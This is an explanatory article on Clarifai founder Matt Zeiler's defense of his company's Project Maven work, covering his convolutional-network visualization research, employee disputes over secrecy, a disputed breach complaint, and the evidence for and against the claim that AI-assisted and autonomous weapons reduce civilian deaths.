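# Matt Zeiler's defense of Clarifai's Project Maven work and of military AI

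## Who is Matt Zeiler, and what does Clarifai's technology do?

Matt Zeiler is a machine learning researcher and the founder of Clarifai, a company known for computer vision, software that finds and names objects, people or scenes in photos and video. His views on military AI drew attention because he publicly defended Clarifai's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to label objects in drone video, just as Google's staff were pressing their company to leave it. Several thousand Google employees demanded in 2018 that Google leave Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. Zeiler made his defense in a blog post that June, and in 2019 he told NPR that he expected the technology to end up in autonomous weapons, according to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*.

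### Career and company

Zeiler trained among the fairly small group of researchers who got neural networks to work on images. He earned his doctorate at New York University, where he worked with the computer scientist Rob Fergus. His other past colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two founders of modern deep learning, and Jeff Dean of Google, according to Nebius (2026), the cloud company that later hired him. In 2013 he started Clarifai in New York and entered the ImageNet contest, in which competing programs sort photos into 1,000 categories. His research produced the top five results in that contest, according to Clarifai's biography of him, *Matthew Zeiler*.

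Clarifai began by providing image recognition for other companies' products. Websites used it to catch nudity and other unwelcome pictures, and doctors used it to spot disease. Clarifai later expanded it into a platform where customers could label their own data and train their own models. By September 2025 the company had moved partly away from vision and was promoting a "Reasoning Engine", software for running language models and AI agents quickly and cheaply on ordinary AI chips.

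That newer software attracted Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI. On May 12, 2026, Nebius announced that it was hiring Clarifai's core engineers and researchers, acquiring its patents on running AI models, and licensing the software. Zeiler's announced new post is senior vice president of research at Nebius. The trade site SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai's compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) described the deal as an "acqui-hire", a purchase made largely for the staff.

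Nebius announced a license rather than a purchase of Clarifai. The license excludes Clarifai's older computer vision models and everything tied to its US government and defense programs. Zeiler's post about the deal, Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), lists the Clarifai brand as another exclusion and mentions that some staff would not be moving. On paper, the parts of the business that caused the Maven dispute stayed in a company that had lost its founder and core team. Neither announcement names a new owner for those parts.

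It is harder to tell whether that company still trades. Raidová (2026) wrote in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* that all Clarifai services would end on July 17, 2026. She is head of marketing at Ximilar, a competitor that was offering to take over Clarifai's customers, and her claim that Nebius acquired Clarifai's models contradicts Nebius's own terms. The date may well be right, but neither Nebius nor Zeiler mentioned a shutdown when they announced the deal.

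### How the network works, and how Zeiler looked inside it

Clarifai's vision products grew out of convolutional neural networks, which recognize images by passing them through layers of learned pattern detectors. By 2013 these networks clearly worked, but researchers had a much weaker understanding of why, so improving them was mostly trial and error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) set out to visualize what each layer had learned and use those visualizations to design a better network.

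A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, known as a filter, across the image. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the output is

$$y_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\,x(c,\,si+u,\,sj+v)\Big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ runs over its three color planes, $u$ and $v$ run over the filter's grid, $b_k$ is a learned constant, and $s$ is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves between stops. A large output means that this patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern. The $\max(0,\cdot)$ throws away negative values, a step known as rectification.

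The outputs of one filter across the whole image make up a feature map, and the first layer of the Zeiler and Fergus network produces 96 such maps. Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every 3-by-3 neighborhood. The second layer runs its own filters over these maps, so it responds to combinations of the first layer's patterns, and the third layer responds to combinations of those. The network has five convolutional layers, followed by two more layers and a classifier that turn the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

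Nobody writes the detectors by hand. Training sets the weights, here with 1.3 million labeled photos and about 12 days on a single graphics card. (This appetite for pictures is how photos from the dating site OkCupid come into Clarifai's story.)

The trouble with the result is that only the first layer is easy to look at. Its filters act directly on pixels, so a researcher can print them as little images. A filter in the fourth layer acts on the outputs of the third, and its weights look like nothing in particular. Zeiler and Fergus got around this with a "deconvolutional" network, which runs the same operations in reverse. They fed in a photo, picked one strong activation in one layer, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the survivor back down. Each layer on the way takes three steps:

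1. Unpooling. Max pooling destroys information, since it keeps one value and drops its neighbors. On the way up, however, the method records where each maximum sat. If the largest value in a neighborhood was in the top right corner, the value goes back to the top right corner on the way down.
2. Rectification. Negative values become zero again, so that the reconstructed maps are positive like the originals.
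3. Filtering. The method applies the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. This spreads an activation back over the patch that produced it.

Repeating the procedure down to the pixels produces a faint fragment of the original photo, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. The positions were recorded from that photo, so the network isn't inventing an image, and each picture explains one activation on one input. Zeiler and Fergus printed the pictures for the nine strongest activations of each feature map to show what they had in common.

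The layers formed a hierarchy. Second-layer maps responded to corners and edges, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh and to text, fourth-layer maps to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in varying poses. The reconstructions also showed some surprising detectors, such as a fifth-layer map that responded to the grass in the background of photos whose subjects had little in common.

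The network might, however, recognize a dog by the lawn around it. To check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square over a photo, position by position, and recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct label most. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the object and not just relying on the scene around it. The test is clever, and people still use versions of it, but the paper prints three photos, which is enough to show that the network can rely on the object but not how often it does so across thousands of photos.

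The pictures were most useful for finding faults. Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to AlexNet, the network Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had used to win the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. AlexNet's first-layer filters had learned very fine patterns and very coarse ones, with little in between. Its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart, because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time. So Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time.

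The new design lowered top-5 error, the share of photos for which the correct label is missing from the network's five likeliest guesses. On the validation photos, a single network had an error of 16.5%, against 18.1% for their replication of AlexNet. On the test photos, five networks voting together had an error of 15.3%, against 16.4% for five AlexNets. The paper's headline figure is 14.8%, but it comes from six networks, one of them with much larger middle layers, so the five-against-five comparison is fairer. Even in that comparison, the filters may not account for all of the improvement, since the new design also restored connections in the middle layers that AlexNet had cut to fit on two graphics cards.

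None of these figures is Clarifai's contest score. According to a footnote in the paper, entries in the 2013 contest had already done better than 14.8%. That contest established Zeiler's commercial reputation.

The deconvolutional method in *Visualizing and Understanding* depends on the recorded positions of the maxima, which a network without max pooling doesn't have. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tested such a network and found that the method gave no sharp, recognizable structure for the network's higher layers. The paper's alternative starts from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the chosen activation.

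In 2025 and 2026 this line of work is called interpretability, and much of it is on language models. Researchers look for features inside a model and trace how one affects another. They can explain many individual features and some short chains of computation, but not yet everything a large model does.

### Dual use, Maven and autonomous weapons

The experiment in the paper most relevant to the later argument over military work tested how well a trained network could be adapted to new sets of images. Zeiler and Fergus froze the layers they had trained on ImageNet and retrained only the final classifier on other photo collections. On Caltech-256, which has 256 categories, this reached 74.2% accuracy with 60 training photos per category, compared with 55.2% for the best earlier method. Six photos per category were enough to beat that earlier record. Once a network has learned edges, textures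 and parts of objects, it needs only a few photos to learn a new kind of object.

This is why object recognition is a clear case of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. A manufacturer looking for cracked parts and an air force looking for trucks need different labels, but their models can start from the same layers. Clarifai sold to both kinds of customer. *The AI Workflow Orchestration Platform*, a version of Clarifai's home page from about 2024, lists content moderation and equipment inspection beside "Intelligence & Surveillance", a service for analyzing video and geospatial data. When Clarifai announced a contract with the Air Force's research laboratory, it said the job was to automatically identify and label objects in full-motion video, to reduce human analysts' workload.

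On PASCAL, however, whose pictures show full scenes, the retrained network averaged 79.0%, against 82.2% for the leading method. Zeiler and Fergus suggested that the difference between PASCAL's pictures and ImageNet's might be to blame. Drone video, shot from high overhead, differs even more from ImageNet's photos, so a commander can infer little about how well a network will work over a battlefield from a good score on everyday photos.

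Project Maven was the Pentagon's attempt to use this technology. The program, also known as Algorithmic Warfare, began in April 2017, and its first task was to apply computer vision to drones in the campaign against ISIS. Although Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had serious ethical concerns about Maven, he told NPR that computer vision could be more accurate than people, who "might miss something or misunderstand something". Clarifai joined early as a contractor. The military later used Maven to help choose targets as well as to label video.

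Before anyone or anything fires on a truck that software has labeled, somebody has to decide that the truck is a lawful target and that an attack is worth the risk to people nearby. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Software that only draws boxes around vehicles for an analyst doesn't meet that definition. But the same software could supply the part of an autonomous weapon that picks out the target, and the engineers who wrote it might not be able to tell from the code which use it would have.

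A weapon has a human in the loop if a person approves each attack, and a human on the loop if it can attack by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. An example of the second is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, and how much the supervision helps depends on how much time the supervisor has to react.

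Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, is looser than many people assume. When Zeiler and his staff were arguing in 2019, it required that the weapons "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that KQED noted many found murky. The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The revised text also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts some types, such as certain supervised defensive systems, and allows a waiver for urgent military need.

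A weapon can meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" without a human in the loop. The directive sets no specific level, and a person can exercise judgment well before any shot by deciding where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long. A commander who releases a weapon to attack any radar it finds within a set area over the next two hours has used judgment, possibly very good judgment, even though nobody approves the individual strikes. Under the directive, a company's object detector could lawfully become part of such a weapon.

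## What did Clarifai do for Project Maven, and why did employees object?

Clarifai's first job for the Pentagon was to detect and count cars and people in drone imagery. The company pitched software for this in 2017, and the Defense Department brought Clarifai into Maven that summer. Clarifai worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a government technology firm. ECS says it has been Maven's prime integrator since 2017, which roughly means it holds the main contract and combines other companies' work.

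Clarifai declined to comment on the contract's price, but Amy Liu, a former employee, put it at $7 million for six months. The contract later ran for two more months. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*, published later in 2018, cited three people familiar with the project who gave no figure but said Maven was much larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals. Most of Clarifai's prospective deals were worth less than $100,000.

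Clarifai's sales had been slow in 2017, a person with knowledge of the finances told Bloomberg, and the company lost its vice presidents of product, engineering and research. One former employee called Maven a lifeline. Zeiler disputed that, saying Clarifai had no cash flow problems and had recently had some profitable months. But he also said he had always seen the contract as a tryout with the Defense Department, and that government work could grow faster than the commercial side, a prospect that could matter a great deal even to a company that wasn't near bankruptcy.

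About ten people worked on the project. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. KQED reported that at first they sat in a windowless room with its glass doors covered, and colleagues walking past wondered what they were doing.

### Who knew that the work was military

A few years earlier, Clarifai had discussed whether to work with two controversial kinds of customer, the military and pornography companies, several of which wanted software to classify their videos. Three people with knowledge of that conversation told Bloomberg that the company decided to avoid both. Zeiler agrees that such discussions took place but says he never ruled out working with the military, and that the company revisits its markets as it evolves.

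Both accounts could be honest. Staff may have understood as a decision what Zeiler understood as a preference for the time being. But some workers complained that the company took on Maven without reopening the discussion, and that complaint holds even if Zeiler never made a promise.

The sharper dispute is over what Zeiler told the people who worked on the project. He says that the contract had to stay secret but that the people assigned to it understood the project. He told NPR that the team was briefed "before even writing a single line of code" and that he also briefed everybody he asked to take part. He had earlier written in Clarifai's blog post *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (June 13, 2018) that every member of the team was informed of the nature of the work.

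Several workers remember it differently. One person who worked directly on the project told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely sure how their technology would be used. Three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler at first didn't fully explain the project even to those building it, and that he had handled no other Clarifai contract this way. Former employees told NPR that information came out gradually over the following months, until the team received an email that gave some details and briefly mentioned something called Project Maven.

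The workers are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets, so there may be fewer than four separate witnesses. Still, Zeiler's statements are compatible with much of what they describe. An engineer can know the "nature of the work", such as finding vehicles in aerial video for a government client, without knowing what the client will do with the results. In his blog post, Zeiler comes close to conceding the workers' account for everyone outside the project. He wrote that Clarifai disclosed Maven to the company "as a government initiative" once the initial contract was final, a description that doesn't identify it as military work.

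Zeiler's defense of how he treated his staff rests partly on the claim that they had a choice. He wrote that two employees decided they no longer wanted to be part of the initiative, and that Clarifai moved them to other projects. He later told Bloomberg that one of the two had a personal objection to working with the government. Many employers would not have offered reassignment, but an employee can only ask for it after learning what the project is, and by the workers' account some of them learned late.

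Nobody has a good count of the objectors. Even people who opposed Maven told Bloomberg that they couldn't say how many others did. Former employees told NPR that many colleagues were comfortable with the project, while others resented the secrecy and some found the work morally troubling. Sean Alger, whom Clarifai hired in May 2018 to build its government business, said an internal poll had a positive result but gave no numbers.

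The damage to trust is better documented. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler's lack of candor hurt morale and made recruiting harder. At least two people left because they feared that military work would crowd out everything else. One of them did not object to Palantir, which was founded to serve the Pentagon and the CIA, because its staff know what they are joining, but said the culture at Clarifai "was kind of the opposite."

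### The breach complaint

Amy Liu raised a different objection outside the company. SC Media's *AI startup Clarifai hacked by Russian operatives during Pentagon Maven project* describes her as an Air Force captain and former Clarifai marketing executive. In June 2018 she filed a complaint with the Defense Department alleging that Clarifai had suffered a security breach, and she described the Maven work to WIRED, which published the story on June 12. She had also sued Clarifai for wrongful termination, claiming it dismissed her for insisting that it report the breach to the Pentagon.

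Liu gave a redacted copy of the lawsuit to the trade press, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* quoted from it. She alleged that on or about November 7, 2017, Clarifai discovered that its systems had been hacked by someone "from Russia, or that was running an IP address through Russia". She also alleged that a binary file on the server was "accidentally" deleted (the quotation marks are in the lawsuit) during the company's own investigation, destroying some of the evidence. She said Clarifai then told her she could either be fired immediately or resign with six weeks' pay if she signed an agreement that included not disclosing the hack.

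Zeiler at first declined to confirm to WIRED that Clarifai was involved in Maven. The day after the story appeared, he published the blog post, which defended the project and disputed Liu's allegations. He wrote in it that staff had found an "untargeted bot", an automated program not aimed at Clarifai in particular, on an isolated research server the previous fall. According to the post, an independent security firm determined that the bot did not access any data, algorithms or code. Zeiler wrote that the server was separate from the systems customers used, and that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure. He also wrote that Clarifai had voluntarily told its customers, including the relevant Defense Department team, and that its general counsel, Caroline McCaffery, had initiated that decision.

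Both sides agree that something got onto a Clarifai server in the fall of 2017, but they disagree about who or what it was, how far it reached and whether Clarifai handled it properly.

The evidence for Russian operatives is weak. An IP address shows where a connection appears to come from, and attackers routinely route their traffic through other countries. Liu acknowledged that possibility in the lawsuit, but SC Media left it out of its headline.

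It is harder to judge how far the intruder got. According to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached*, WIRED had seen an incident report indicating that all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data could have been compromised. This can be consistent with the audit, because a first report often lists what an intruder could have reached, and a later investigation establishes what it did reach. However, if the deletion happened as Liu described, the auditors had less evidence, and a finding that the bot accessed nothing would deserve less confidence. Zeiler did not name the security firm in his post.

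Two people told WIRED that Clarifai waited at least several weeks before telling the Pentagon. That delay could be serious under federal rules. A regulation quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Project Maven Data Breach Alleged in Civil Suit* (2018) requires a defense contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting a covered system, or the defense information on it, to review the damage and "rapidly report" the incident. The regulation defines "rapidly" as within 72 hours.

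Zeiler did not deny the delay. He wrote that Clarifai notified customers "following a full assessment", including the external audit, but he gave no date. An audit of that kind would normally take longer than three days. His better defense is that the reporting rule may not have applied if the server held no defense information and had no connection to the Maven work. His word "voluntarily" fits that reading. Neither Liu nor Zeiler has published evidence that would settle what was on the server.

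No court decided the matter. Liu declined a Bloomberg interview later in 2018, saying she had reached a settlement that forbade it. The terms are not public, and a settlement is not an admission by either side. The Pentagon has not published a finding on her complaint. Clarifai continued to receive Maven work, which suggests that the Pentagon did not consider the incident disqualifying, though it could have reached that view for many reasons.

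### Neural Net One and the ethics post

Zeiler responded to the controversy by expanding the government business. He had announced a Washington office in the June post, and later that year it became Neural Net One, a subsidiary that would handle only government work. It would seek contracts in defense, intelligence, disaster relief, border security and environmental monitoring. Alger's office had 11 people, more than a tenth of Clarifai's workforce.

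Zeiler told Bloomberg that staffing issues were one reason to set up a subsidiary that operated on its own. The arrangement made sense for engineers who objected to doing the work themselves, but it didn't address objections to Clarifai selling the technology to the military, since both offices belonged to the same company.

Alger thought the protests elsewhere could help him. He said Google was one of his largest competitors, and if it wanted to leave the market, "I imagine that only increases my chances of success."

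Zeiler also said in 2018 that Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department. On March 1, 2019, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that the post meant to oversee the ethics of its projects had never materialized. Metz's sources said Zeiler told staff that Clarifai was too small for internal ethics officers. A company of roughly a hundred people can't staff every function a large one has, but Clarifai was about that size when Zeiler made the promise, and it had found 11 people for government work.

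### The letter and the meeting

Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in early 2017, shortly before the Maven contract. She headed its image annotation work (labeling the pictures from which a network learns), according to her profile at ICRAC, a committee of researchers who campaign for limits on robotic weapons. She also explained the company's products to customers. In *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019), an essay published by the ACLU, she recalled brilliant colleagues and a program called Clarifai 4 Good, through which the company helped students and charities.

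O'Sullivan's doubts grew over months as she talked with friends and colleagues about where object detection in aerial photography might lead. The Pentagon described Maven as a way to count things. She wrote in her ACLU essay that it might be just that or might be a targeting system for autonomous drones, and that a tech worker had no way to tell. The secrecy in the office was part of the moral problem for her as well as a grievance about management, because staff who don't know what a system is for can't judge whether they should be building it.

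In January 2019 she wrote to Zeiler and the whole staff. "We have serious concerns about recent events," she wrote, and asked whether Clarifai would tell employees who its customers were, whether it would vet how they used the technology, and whether it cared if they used it to hurt people. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) reports that she was writing on behalf of a group of employees and asked Zeiler to commit to a series of ethical measures. One was to sign a pledge by AI researchers never to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons.

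Most of this is milder than what Google's staff had demanded. The questions are largely about disclosure and vetting, and a company could answer them well and keep its Pentagon contracts. The pledge is the exception, because it would have ruled out one use of the technology.

Metz reported that the employees were also unsure that regulation was the answer and placed the immediate responsibility on the company. O'Sullivan soon moved away from that position. By March she was calling on governments to ban autonomous weapons, and in August she told Maldonado that "the best way to impact change is through legislation and regulation." She said that tech workers have a lot of power but executives have more.

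The sources date the letter differently, though the difference doesn't affect the dispute. KQED reports that O'Sullivan sent it on the night of January 16 and that Zeiler addressed the staff a week later. According to Metz, the letter appeared on a company message board in late January, and the meeting took place a few days later.

Accounts of what Zeiler said at the meeting differ slightly, even O'Sullivan's own two. She told NPR that Zeiler said the technology "was likely to be used for weapons", specifically autonomous weapons. In her ACLU essay, published that March, she wrote that he had announced he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government." The NPR version has Zeiler predicting how the technology would be used, but not saying he was willing to sell it for that purpose.

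Metz relied on three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said Zeiler told employees that Clarifai's technology would one day contribute to autonomous weapons. Their account, again of a prediction, is closer to what O'Sullivan told NPR than to her essay, though the essay cites the Times report.

Zeiler confirmed the prediction to NPR. He said Clarifai would not build missiles, but its technology would be useful for them. Through partnerships with the Defense Department and other contractors, he said, "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons." He did not deny O'Sullivan's description of the meeting, and he argued that the technology would save lives.

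All three accounts agree that Zeiler told his staff to expect their work to end up in autonomous weapons. "Totally willing to sell" appears only in an essay written to persuade, and it may be O'Sullivan's summary of Zeiler's attitude rather than his words. It is still a fair summary for an employee deciding whether to stay, because Zeiler expected Clarifai's product to end up in such weapons, thought that was a good thing and kept selling to the Pentagon.

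O'Sullivan resigned the next day. "I was very surprised and had to follow my conscience," she told Maldonado. She later joined a startup working on trustworthy AI. Zeiler and Clarifai did not answer Maldonado's requests for comment.

### What the contracts paid for afterwards

Clarifai's Maven work expanded beyond counting cars. Jack Poulson of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry examined federal spending records for three contracts held by ECS Federal, the first of which began in September 2018. *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (Poulson, 2021) found that Clarifai received more than $25 million under them. Only Microsoft, with $31.6 million, received more as a subcontractor. The $25 million does not include the original 2017 contract.

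Poulson had to infer from the descriptions of individual payments that these contracts belonged to Maven. The Pentagon's inspector general later listed two of the three as Maven contracts, and Poulson (2022) pointed out in *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* that the third began after the period the inspector general examined. The records are also incomplete, since Google doesn't appear in them as a subcontractor, although the Pentagon confirmed that it was one.

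According to the payment descriptions, Clarifai was to deploy video analysis on classified systems and develop machine learning for satellite images. It was also to develop facial recognition, which goes well beyond telling a person from a car. The Pentagon was also paying for a filter for "NSFW" (not safe for work) images in captured enemy material and publicly available information. Detecting nudity on websites had been one of Clarifai's first commercial products.

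In June 2018, Zeiler wrote that Clarifai was using "the same widely-available version" of its technology that any developer could access. That may have been accurate at the time, but it poorly describes the later work, in which the Pentagon paid Clarifai to develop new capabilities and install them on classified systems.

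## What is Zeiler's case for military AI and autonomous weapons, and does it hold?

Zeiler argues that AI saves lives by making weapons more accurate, including weapons that choose their own targets. He made the argument most fully in a 2019 statement to Cade Metz of The New York Times. *Is Ethical Artificial Intelligence Even Possible?* (Low, 2019) reposts Metz's article. "A.I. is an essential tool in helping weapons become more accurate," Zeiler said, and he listed the benefits as less collateral damage and fewer civilian casualties and friendly-fire incidents. Metz also reported his view that autonomous weapons would be more accurate than weapons under human control. "Ethical autonomous weapons" is a reasonable summary of that view, but Zeiler is not on record using the phrase.

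Zeiler's accuracy argument matters most, because it is the only one that implies civilians on the other side would be better off. His other arguments concern China, Clarifai's distance from the weapons, the kinds of targets the military attacks, and national security.

### Would more accurate weapons save lives?

People do make terrible targeting mistakes. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Maven had no part in it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes a Maven team member who said AI would have saved them and blamed Google's resistance for delaying it. Another team member, who witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot." Both men were guessing, and both had worked on the software. Still, a detector processes every frame and doesn't get tired, so it could plausibly detect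 a child whom an analyst had missed.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had already made a more careful version of the argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers commit some unlawful killings out of fear or anger, or because they see what they expect to see. A robot feels no fear, and since it needn't protect itself, it can hold fire until it has better information. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. He thought such robots might eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he supported a moratorium on using them until they did. Zeiler's public statements contain no such condition.

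Both men compare a machine with a person, but the military could also give the person the software and still require approval for each strike. If a detector spots a child in the yard, a human operator can call off the attack. Most of the accuracy argument therefore supports computer vision with a human in the loop. To justify autonomous weapons, Zeiler would also have to show that waiting for approval makes things worse, which it sometimes might. O'Sullivan conceded in her ACLU essay that a remote pilot can lose the video feed at the crucial moment, and that jamming can make the person in the loop useless.

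Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, makes probably the strongest academic reply in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argues that a decision to kill is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether that particular killing is justified, and that software that matches patterns hasn't considered anything. On this view, a lower error rate doesn't make the decision less arbitrary, much as a more accurate sentencing program wouldn't give a defendant a trial. But people living under the drones may care more about how many of them die than about who made the decision. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians, Asaro's position would become hard to defend.

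An invented example shows why a good detector may not be good enough. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of all others, and that an army uses it on 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Then

$$\text{true alarms}=0.95\times 20=19,\qquad \text{false alarms}=0.01\times 9{,}980\approx 100.$$

About five out of six alarms are false, because civilian vehicles far outnumber real targets. The detector would still help an analyst, who would have about 119 vehicles to check instead of 10,000. But a weapon that fired at every alarm would be disastrous, because most of the vehicles it hit would be civilian.

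In a second invented example, better software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 10% to 5%, but finds targets so quickly that the army goes from 100 strikes to 1,000. Wrong strikes rise from 10 to 50. Zeiler could reply that the army might have attacked all 1,000 targets anyway, in which case the software has prevented 50 wrong strikes. His argument therefore depends on whether AI mostly improves strikes that would have happened anyway or adds new ones.

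### O'Sullivan's six objections

O'Sullivan's essay gives six reasons to reject autonomous weapons:

1. Accidents. Recognition software always has an error rate, often a higher one for people with darker skin, and it has bugs. She imagined a solar-powered drone that hunts one person and rejects the command to shut down.
2. Hacking. If a weapon can receive commands, even just an order to stop, an enemy may be able to send them too.
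3. The black box. Programmers often can't explain why a network produced a particular result, so nobody could say why the weapon killed someone.
4. Morality and context. Software may see that a person is carrying a weapon, but it can't tell whether terrorists forced that person to help them. A soldier can weigh this and answer for the decision.
5. Speed. Swarms of armed drones would act faster than people can follow, and their behavior would differ each time, so that humans could only work out afterwards what had happened.
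6. Escalation. Governments will kill more readily if doing so doesn't endanger their own soldiers, and if the people who launch the weapons are far from the violence.

Accidents and hacking are real risks, but they are weak objections by themselves, since soldiers also make mistakes and an enemy can also hijack a piloted drone. The objection that neural networks are black boxes is especially awkward for Zeiler, because he made his name with a method for looking inside them. Each picture the method produces explains only one activation on one photo, which falls far short of explaining why a weapon fired.

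The objection about context is the strongest one against the accuracy argument, because killing a man can be wrong even when a detector has correctly identified that he is holding a rifle.

O'Sullivan's evidence for escalation is poor. She cites S.L.A. Marshall's *Men Against Fire* for the claim that over 70% of bullets in the Second World War were not aimed to kill. Marshall's famous figure was about how many men fired at all, and historians have doubted that he ever collected the data for it. But the objection doesn't depend on his figure, and it gives a reason to expect the pattern in the second invented example, where strikes become so easy that their number grows faster than their accuracy.

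### How accurate has Maven been?

There are few published figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. In December 2017, a week into Maven's first combat trials in the Middle East, its software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Results in Somalia that winter were much worse. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the labels flickered on and off because the software judged each video frame separately. The operators soon stopped using it.

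Maven later sent someone to help them, and during a live raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Zeiler had this kind of success in mind. But Kraus notes in his review of Manson's book that Maven's detections at this stage were wrong more than half the time.

In one published comparison, Maven identified tanks less accurately than soldiers did. Soldiers were correct 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot. Maven may have improved since then, and it can search far more imagery than any team of analysts. But Zeiler was claiming greater accuracy five years before those figures appeared.

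Accurate detection may not be enough. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an example from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but if Barakat is telling the truth, the mistake was about who was inside, and a better vehicle detector wouldn't have corrected it.

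Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures. Strikes rose from 64 in the two years before to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The minimum number of civilian deaths per strike therefore rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

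These figures don't support the claim that AI was reducing civilian deaths, but they also don't show that Maven caused the deaths. President Trump had recently designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the standard for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the operators had disconnected Maven for some of the period.

Maven has since grown much larger. Its main product is now Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers data from drones, satellites and other sources and helps officers choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports its use across the Pentagon. More than fifty companies have contributed to the platform. Clarifai's software may not be in it today, so the platform's recent record tests Zeiler's argument rather than his product.

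Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that the US could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once large language models were added. That is at least a fiftyfold increase. If the military used all of this capacity, its error rate would have to fall by the same factor, say from 10% to 0.2%, to keep the number of wrong strikes from rising.

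The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has been the largest test so far. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Manson cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason for the first day's total, but US Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Almost nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

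A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab raised the question of civilian harm again. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's warning draws on experience with similar systems and doesn't establish that AI selected the school.

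A person still makes the final decision to strike, so Maven Smart System is not an autonomous weapon, but people do less than before. Manson told Hendrix that the cycle leading to a strike used to involve humans at six points, and that computers were replacing them at three. She also described an Army targeter who was clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target, according to GZERO Media (2026). Approving targets this way technically keeps a human in the loop but provides little of the protection that human review is meant to give.

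### Is China a good enough reason?

Zeiler told NPR that countries like China were already building such weapons and that the US needed to do more, KQED reports. This argument can hold even if the one about accuracy fails. If an enemy's weapons react faster than people can, the side that waits for human approval may lose, so the US may not be able to insist on that approval. American planners worry especially about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which jamming could cut drones off from their operators.

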